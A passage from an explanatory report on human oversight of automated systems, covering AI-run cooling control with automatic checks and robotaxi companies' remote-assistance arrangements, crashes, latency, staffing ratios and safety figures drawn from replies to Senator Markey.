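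Direct control by the AI also saves operators time, as long as the automatic checks work. An operator who spent two minutes reviewing a recommendation every five minutes would be busy for 24 minutes of every hour. With automatic checks, the operator needs to step in only when something looks wrong. But the operator still has to recognise when to leave AI control, and may get little practice at running the cooling by the older rules.

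This arrangement is more forgiving than the one in Tempe because its pace is slow and it has a ready-made fallback. To judge how well it works, an engineer would also need to know how often the local control system rejected an action, how many of those actions were dangerous, and how often operators left AI control because they noticed a problem that both checks had missed.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

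A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, usually with no one in the driver's seat. Its software can ask remote staff for help with a confusing situation, such as a blocked road. Staff at different companies have different powers, according to the companies' 2026 replies to Senator Markey, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey used for its investigation:

| Company | Advice that remote staff can give | Power to move the vehicle |
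|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | None |
| Tesla | Advise the vehicle or change its path | Drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | Prompt a stopped vehicle to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | None |

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

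Remote operators can cause accidents when they take over the driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two such crashes in Austin, Texas, based on data from the US road-safety regulator. In July 2025, an employee in the car asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers. Estimating the risk of remote driving would also require knowing how often operators took over safely.

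Remote agents can also give wrong advice. All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office disputes this, citing an NTSB investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The agent's error and the vehicle's failure to catch it may be linked, because a vehicle is most likely to request help in situations that its software handles poorly, and it must use the same software to check the answer.

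The senator's staff also worry about transmission delays. One-way delays at Waymo are typically about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. The difference matters little when agents give advice, since they take seconds to review a scene and respond. It would matter more if they drove the cars remotely. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds, before the operator has begun to react.

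Waymo's agents do not continuously watch any vehicles, so they avoid the long waits for a rare danger that Mackworth studied. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo says that a car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent to answer a request, and that it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The company argues that the number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well its cars drive. This is a fair objection to counting every request as a human intervention, but counting only the requests that agents answered would avoid the problem.

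Waymo also keeps its number of vehicles per operator confidential, but its published mileage allows a better estimate than the earlier figure of 43, which included parked cars. Waymo reports that its cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If they average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at any time. With roughly 70 agents on duty, that is about 23 moving cars per agent. At 20 mph, there would be about 17. Some agents also have other duties, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police.

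Requests for help may also cluster, as alarms do in a rainstorm. Zoox says it tracks its remote staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, brings in more staff, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Taking vehicles out of service limits how many requests arise, whereas raising an alarm threshold would leave the same vehicles on the road with fewer warnings.

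Waymo reports that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over their first 127 million autonomous miles than human drivers had in the same areas. The company's figure covers the whole service, including the driving software, the choice of roads and the remote staff, so it cannot be used to work out how many crashes the staff prevented or caused.
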